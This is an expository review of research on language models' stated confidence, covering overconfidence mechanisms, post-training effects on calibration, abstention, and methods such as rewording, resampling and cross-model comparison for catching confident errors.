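A model might work out a stated percentage when someone asks for it, by going back over the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. They changed the model's internal activity at chosen positions in the text and measured the effect on its confidence rating.

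The rating depended on the model's activity at the line break right after the answer. These models process text from left to right, so the later request for a rating could not have affected that activity. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence there raised the rating, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Copying in the activity from a low-confidence question also lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Changes at the next token had no such effect.

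The researchers also blocked information from reaching the position where the model outputs its rating. Blocking information coming from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test, while blocking information coming from the line break changed up to 21%. The line-break effect appeared only with a short prompt, perhaps because a longer one gives the information other routes.

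Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the internal activity at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But in Gemma, stated confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

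### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that inflate stated confidence. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions from three datasets, then asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 99. The scores were high for both right and wrong answers and did little to tell them apart.

The last column shows the lowest average confidence Qwen could have had in its wrong answers, given its published averages. Its average would be this low if every right answer had received the maximum score of 99.

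| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Minimum mean on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | about 17% | 66 | 59 |
| NQOpen | about 21% | 76 | 70 |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 91 | 77 |

(The accuracy for PopQA is an estimate from the mean confidence and the ECE.)

To trace where the high confidence scores come from inside the network, the researchers measured confidence as the average logit for high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus the average logit for low numbers, such as 10 and 20. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and selected the cases in which this lowered the measure. In these cases, the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

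Comparing the two versions identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, reduced the measure by 74% to 79%. Many of the components were the same across all three datasets.

A control experiment tested whether these components respond to truth. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the average change in the measure for Qwen on PopQA, for each type of replacement.

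| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The fall was almost as large for another wrong answer as for the right one, and slightly larger for an absurd one. The measure depended on whether the text contained the model's original answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was true.

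This is also evidence against the simplest version of the habit account. If the model had only learned to sound sure, it should have sounded sure about "board game" too. The results better fit a model that prefers its own answer and has components that turn this preference into a very high confidence score. The researchers selected these cases, so the results don't show how common they are. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were completely different.

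Weakening the components made the scores much better calibrated. The best setting lowered Qwen's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. However, a model that stated 17% for every PopQA question would have a Brier score of about 0.14. On MMLU, the best Brier score was 0.263, worse than the 0.234 a model would get by always stating 62.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering scores in general, and little from better separating wrong answers from right ones.

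### Does confidence affect what the model does?

A connection between confidence scores and other behaviour would suggest that the scores are more than a way of talking. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this connection in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. They first recorded each model's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

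GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, where it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on much better than the questions' difficulty did. But abstaining was not very selective, since it cut right answers by about half and wrong answers by a little under two-thirds.

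The researchers then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, without changing what it had learned. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but it answered far more questions, so wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions.

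The method partly guarantees this result. The researchers built the pattern by comparing trials in which the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option with trials in which it was not. The model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so shifting probability to the other options has to reduce abstention. The confidence scores from the first round are better evidence, because the models could not abstain in that round and the scores still predicted abstention in all four models.

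Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse at identifying right answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, builds on this difference to propose that stated confidence shows how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The test compares two AUROC values, one for predicting whether the model will later commit to its answer and one for predicting whether the answer is right. For numerical confidence in non-reasoning models, the AUROC for commitment was typically 0.20 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02.

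Any model that abstains below a certain confidence would show such a gap, even if its confidence were simply a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance. On this account, a confident error is a wrong answer that the model would keep if it could withdraw it.

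A model can use its confidence to decide which answers to withhold and still set the threshold badly. In the contrast task from the ideal-observer study, Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were correct. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, so its confidence ranked the answers well, but its cutoff was far too strict.

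### Where the studies disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a model has any estimate of its uncertainty before it writes out alternatives. Podolak and Verma, who studied DeepSeek-R1-32B, concluded that it doesn't. But the Gemma experiments on stated confidence showed a usable signal right after a short answer, with no written reasoning. Differences between the models may explain the conflicting results. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, Kumaran and colleagues found that information about confidence was also spread across the reasoning text.

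The studies also differ on whether a model's internal activity predicts its errors better than its outputs do. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activity just before it answered did not. A classifier trained on that activity had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, against 0.62 for token probabilities. But Xia and colleagues found that a classifier using activity at the end of the answer reached 0.88 on PopQA, compared with 0.84 for token probabilities. The classifiers used activity from different points in the text and were tested on different questions, so both results could be right.

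The two accounts of how models produce a stated number also sound very different, since one describes a sophisticated evaluation and the other describes components that push the number up whether or not the answer is true. This may be partly because Gemma 3 27B was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, while the 3-billion-parameter models were extremely overconfident on two of their three datasets.

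Most of the evidence about internal activity comes from small and medium-sized models:

| Subject of the study | Models |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Qwen at 7 billion parameters, two Gemma models at 12 billion, Gemini Flash 3 |
| Predicting one's own accuracy | Ten models, described as 3 to 9 billion |
| Components that inflate confidence | Two models at 3 billion, with a check at 7 billion |
| When stated confidence forms | 7, 24 and 27 billion |
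| Confidence and abstention | 27, 80 and 671 billion, and GPT-4o; internal activity only at 27 billion |
| Commitment and correctness | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 at 235 billion; internal activity only at 27 and 31 billion |

None of the studies covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Those models may make fewer confident errors, but there is no comparable evidence about what their confidence measures.

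### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The early evidence that it harms calibration came from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

More recent tests show that the damage to calibration varies a lot between models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format in six open-weight models. On MMLU, the training alone raised the average ECE of token probabilities by 13 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format added less than 3 points to the ECE. Training raised ECE only from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

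One cause may be that the two stages reward different things. Suppose answer A is right with a chance q and answer B with a chance 1 − q, and the model gives A with a probability p. Learning to predict text pushes p towards q, as the logarithmic score does. Reinforcement learning often gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

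As with the linear score, complete certainty gives the best expected result whenever q is above one half. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right, the model should learn to give A every time, and the token probability of A will approach 100%. The 40% of cases in which A is wrong then become confident errors. In practice, training usually stops before this point, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

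Measurements during training fit this explanation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, as it learned mathematics from rewards for correct answers. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers, and the scores varied less.

Human preferences can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the models developers use to score replies during training often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. This supports a moderate version of the habit account, in which post-training strengthens a signal that was already there.

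The base models' confidence signal seems to survive instruction training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) took patterns of internal activity associated with confidence from base models and added them to the instruction-trained versions. This still raised or lowered the stated confidence in three model families.

Post-training can also improve calibration if developers reward it directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce calibration, which needs its own training objective. Its method reads confidence from the network instead of from a number the model writes, and it improved accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a training stage before reinforcement learning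 to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence scores. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

For confident errors, the gain in discrimination matters more than better calibration, because lowering every score can improve calibration without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that such methods should be tested on subjects far from the training data, where their models went back to being confident in whatever answer they gave most consistently.

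## Can altered inputs or other checks expose a confident error?

Someone who doubts a confident answer can ask the question again in different words. If the answer changes, at least one version must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model that has learned something false will usually repeat it however the question is worded. Comparing the answer with other models' answers catches some of these errors, but not those the models share.

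### Seven versions of one question

The simplest score is the share of a text's versions that get the same answer. In *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) rewrote each text in three ways: they switched between active and passive voice, added a double negative, and replaced words with synonyms. If a model labels the original and two of the rewrites "biased" and the third "unbiased", its confidence in "biased" is 75%. The researchers used these scores to choose better labels, not to look for confident errors.

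Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, count matching pairs of answers instead. They rewrite a problem in seven ways, for example by reordering the facts, turning it into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. The score is

perturbation consistency = matching pairs / all pairs

Suppose the seven versions produce the answer "A" twice, "B" three times and no usable answer twice. Seven answers form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. The two As make one matching pair and the three Bs make three. The two missing answers don't count as matching each other or any other answer. Four of the 21 pairs therefore match, giving a consistency of 4/21, or 0.19.

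Missing answers lower this score substantially. The five usable answers form ten pairs, and counting only those pairs would give a consistency of 0.40. A model that answered "B" five times and ran out of space twice would score only 10/21, or 0.48, even though all five answers agreed.

The example closely follows a real case in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B correctly answered "E" to a competition problem about a complex number. On the seven rewrites, it answered "E" twice and "A" three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. The low consistency was a false alarm, and a majority vote among the rewrites would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

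### How many errors pass the check

A simpler check is to repeat the prompt unchanged. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) put 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, five times each with random sampling, and took the most common answer as the model's final one.

| | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
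| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

An error was more than six times as likely when any of the five answers differed. But the check missed 40 of the 101 errors because all five answers were identical.

The results are also inflated by the 30 prompts that asked for a reply obeying some rule, such as writing a list in a particular format. For these, the recorded "answer" was the result of a program that checked whether the reply obeyed the rule, so anyone with that program would already know whether the reply was right. AUROC was 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics problems. The two lower figures are a better guide to how the check would work in practice.

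Asking a model the same question more times exposes only some errors. If the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 90%, five samples all agree on it 59% of the time, and twenty samples all agree on it 12% of the time. If the probability is 99.9%, all twenty samples agree on it 98% of the time.

Rewording can reveal that an answer depends on phrasing, which repetition would miss. But Bao and colleagues tested whether inconsistency predicts how hard a problem is, not whether an answer is wrong. They defined difficulty as the share of other models that got the problem wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between inconsistency and difficulty was 0.53 and 0.56, about twice that of a measure based on token probabilities. The correlation was 0.49 among problems the model got right and only 0.18 among those it got wrong.

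They also used consistency to decide which questions to send from a small model to GPT-5.5. The best policy sent questions with moderate consistency, because the larger model often failed on the least consistent ones too. It beat the strongest alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points. However, such a policy keeps the small model's most consistent answers, including its stable errors.

### Does asking again add anything to the probabilities?

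A developer who can read a model's probabilities may not need to alter the input, though the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, not language models. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) altered pictures in six mild ways, such as rotating them by two degrees, blurring them or adding a little noise. Their consistency score averages two quantities: the share of altered pictures that keep their label, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

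In the main comparison, the consistency score separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.819. The chosen-class probability from the unaltered picture did better, with an AUROC of 0.876, and needed only one run of the network instead of seven.

Checking consistency across altered pictures worked badly on confident errors in particular. Each run had about 600 predictions with a probability of at least 0.90, and about 15 of them were wrong. On these predictions, the share of altered pictures that kept their label had an AUROC of 0.508, about chance. The full consistency score had an AUROC of 0.692, and the gap between the top two logits had one of 0.773.

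The reason is simple arithmetic. Altering an input changes every logit a little, and a rival overtakes the leading answer only if

rival's change − leader's change ≥ leader's original lead

In the earlier example with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the wrong answer A led by 4. A rewording that lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 1 still leaves A ahead by 2. Whether the answer changes depends on the original lead, which the developer can already see, and on how far the logits move. Altering the input can add information only if the logits behind wrong answers move differently from those behind right answers with the same lead. The movements differed little in the image tests, where the size of the movement had an AUROC of just 0.515 among pictures with similar leads.

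The inequality applies to any model that picks the option with the largest logit, including a language model choosing among four letters. The finding about how far the logits move may not hold for language models. When a language model reasons before answering, or its developer withholds the probabilities, the top option's lead over the others may also be uninformative or unavailable. Asking again can then be worthwhile, even if it would add little when a good probability is available.

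Altering pictures did help when something in the picture had distorted the classifier's confidence. On noisy pictures, the consistency score beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The nearest equivalent for text might be to remove hidden characters or correct the spelling and then ask the model again, but Kalita and Singh did not test text.

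The consistency score also detected attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to the pixels to force a wrong label. For the weakest attack tested, it separated attacked pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the chosen-class probability. The probability did worse than chance because the attack gave the wrong labels very high probabilities. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by also making the wrong label stable, but in one such test only 6% of attacks still changed the label.

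Even a barely trained classifier can get a high consistency score. The researchers trained one for only 50 steps on pictures from ten classes. It was right 79% of the time, but its average confidence was 25%. Its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained version's 0.955, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes and these hardly changed when the picture did. Comparing accuracy with confidence showed that the classifier was underconfident, which the consistency score did not reveal.

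### Nudging the model's internal state

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, alter a language model's internal activity instead of its input. Their method, CCPS, starts from the activity in the last layer, which the model uses to compute its logits. For each token in the answer, CCPS finds the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest, pushes the activity in that direction in five increasing steps, and recomputes the logits at each step.

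If a small push puts another token ahead, the original choice was fragile. CCPS records how big a push this takes, along with other measurements such as the top token's lead after each push. A small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong converts these measurements into a probability that the answer is correct.

The tests used four open-weight models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and three question sets based on MMLU. Compared with the strongest earlier method, CCPS on average lowered ECE by about 55% and the Brier score by 21%, and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points.

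CCPS improved discrimination much less consistently than calibration. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's ECE to 6.3 points, from 12.1 with the better of two leading alternatives, and raised its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.82. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 10.7 to 6.5 points, but AUROC stayed at 0.77. When these two models answered in their own words, one of the older methods had a higher AUROC than CCPS.

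It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the pushes. The classifier also uses measurements from the unaltered model, and the spread of the original probabilities was among the most influential. CCPS works from activity the model has already produced and never reruns the whole model on a new input, so it is more like SAPLMA, the classifier of internal activity described earlier, than like asking the question again. It needs a supply of answers marked right or wrong and access to the network, so outsiders can't use it on closed commercial models.

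### Why a stable false belief gets through

Rewording the question, repeating it or blurring the input exposes answers that depend on a detail of the input or on a near tie between possible answers. A false belief learned in training depends on neither and can be as stable as a true one (see the previous section).

Kalita and Singh produced this kind of error on purpose. They removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from an image classifier's training data, then tested it on equal numbers of pictures from every class. It recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time but gave the same label to 82% of the altered versions of those pictures, so most of its answers about them were wrong and stable.

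CCPS has a better chance of catching such errors because it learns from answers marked right or wrong, and so could detect any internal difference between a model's true and false beliefs. If the model represents both in the same way, CCPS has no difference to detect, and a check needs information from outside the model, such as a reference work, a person or a model with different training.

### Asking a different model

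Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a comparison with other language models to the usual check of whether a model agrees with itself. They measure how close two answers are in meaning and calculate

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

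cross-model disagreement = total disagreement − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Three other models always answer "Canberra" and a fourth always answers "Sydney". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, self-disagreement is 0 and total disagreement is 0.75. The whole 0.75 comes from comparing the first model's answers with those of the other models, so repeating the question to the first model alone would not have revealed a problem.

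The researchers tested five models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation and mathematics. Both methods used ten answers per question, with all ten from one model for self-disagreement and two from each of the five models for total disagreement. Hamidieh says in MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried more complex ways of choosing the models, but taking them from different companies worked best.

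Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The biggest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, which a repetition check would rate as most reliable. Among these, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it can help identify errors that repetition misses.

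The results for larger commercial models were mixed. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions described earlier, the comparison raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Comparing a model's answer with those of other models can also raise false alarms. If each model is good at different questions, a right answer may look suspicious because the others got it wrong. Models also disagree on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a summary, even when they all do well. The method worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right and the answer had one standard phrasing.

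Gains were small on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. The researchers attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers. Another possible reason is that models trained on similar text have learned the same misconceptions and so agree on the wrong answer.

### When models share a mistake

Studies disagree about how often different models make the same errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats across samples rarely overlap with those of other models. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found, in a multiple-choice test of 15 models, that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

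The form of the question may explain some of this conflict. If a question has only three wrong options, two models guessing randomly among them would match a third of the time, whereas an open-ended question has countless possible wrong answers. But the 87% agreement in the legal test is far above a third, so the models must have favored the same wrong options.

A majority vote of the 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, so the best model was right and the vote was wrong on at least 6% of the questions. A user who rejected the best model's answer whenever the vote differed would have rejected those right answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key had no way to know which model that was.

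*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two. If this pattern holds for newer models, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than it seems. The gains Hamidieh and colleagues found with small models might also shrink.

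### How to report confident errors

An evaluation of any of these scores should show how often it lets a confident error through. Five figures are enough for most purposes, each for clean and for altered inputs:

- accuracy
- mean confidence on right answers
- mean confidence on wrong answers
- the share of all answers that are wrong and above a stated threshold
- the error rate as the system withholds its least confident answers

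To get the last of these, a researcher sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a share of them, such as the top 80%, and counts the errors in that share. Repeating this for other shares gives a curve. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the researcher keeps fewer answers.

The curve can also show where a check can no longer lower the error rate. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, 19.4% of answers were wrong. Keeping only cases with five matching answers, which made up 81% of the total, cut the error rate to 9.5%. A stricter cutoff couldn't lower it further because all the remaining answers, including the 40 stable errors, had the same perfect score.

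Averaging the whole curve into one number can hide what happens at the share of answers a developer plans to withhold. In the study by Hamidieh and colleagues, total disagreement had a better average than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. But when the system withheld a tenth of its answers, total disagreement gave higher accuracy on only four tasks, lower accuracy on four and the same on two. When the system withheld a fifth, total disagreement gave higher accuracy on eight tasks and lower on two.

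The table uses invented results for two models that each answer 100 questions and have identical results on clean inputs. Both models get the same linear signed score, described earlier, but the separate figures show that they have opposite problems.

| Measure | Both models, clean | Model X, altered | Model Y, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 71% | 83% |
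| Mean confidence when right | 85% | 83% | 51% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 63% | 78% | 35% |
| Wrong with confidence of 90% or more | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| Error rate, answering everything | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Error rate, answering the top 80% | 9% | 26% | 9% |
| Error rate, answering the top 50% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Answers accepted at a cutoff of 80% | 80, of which 7 wrong | 80, of which 21 wrong | none |

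Model X makes more mistakes on altered inputs and stays confident when it is wrong. Withholding the least confident half of its answers hardly improves accuracy on the rest, because many of the wrong answers are among its most confident. Those answers would still rank among its most confident if its scores were rescaled.

Model Y is as accurate as before, and its confidence still ranks the answers equally well. Only the overall level of confidence has dropped, which rescaling could correct if the system can detect altered inputs.

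The last row shows what would happen if a developer chose a cutoff of 80% on clean inputs and kept it. Model X's system would accept three times as many wrong answers as before and send the same number for review. Model Y's system would send every question to a person, which is expensive but safe. The error rates for a fixed share of answers don't show this difference in workload, so an evaluation should also report how many answers pass the cutoff.

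A small test can miss confident errors if they are rare. If 1% of a model's answers are confident errors, a test of 100 questions has about a 37% chance of containing none.
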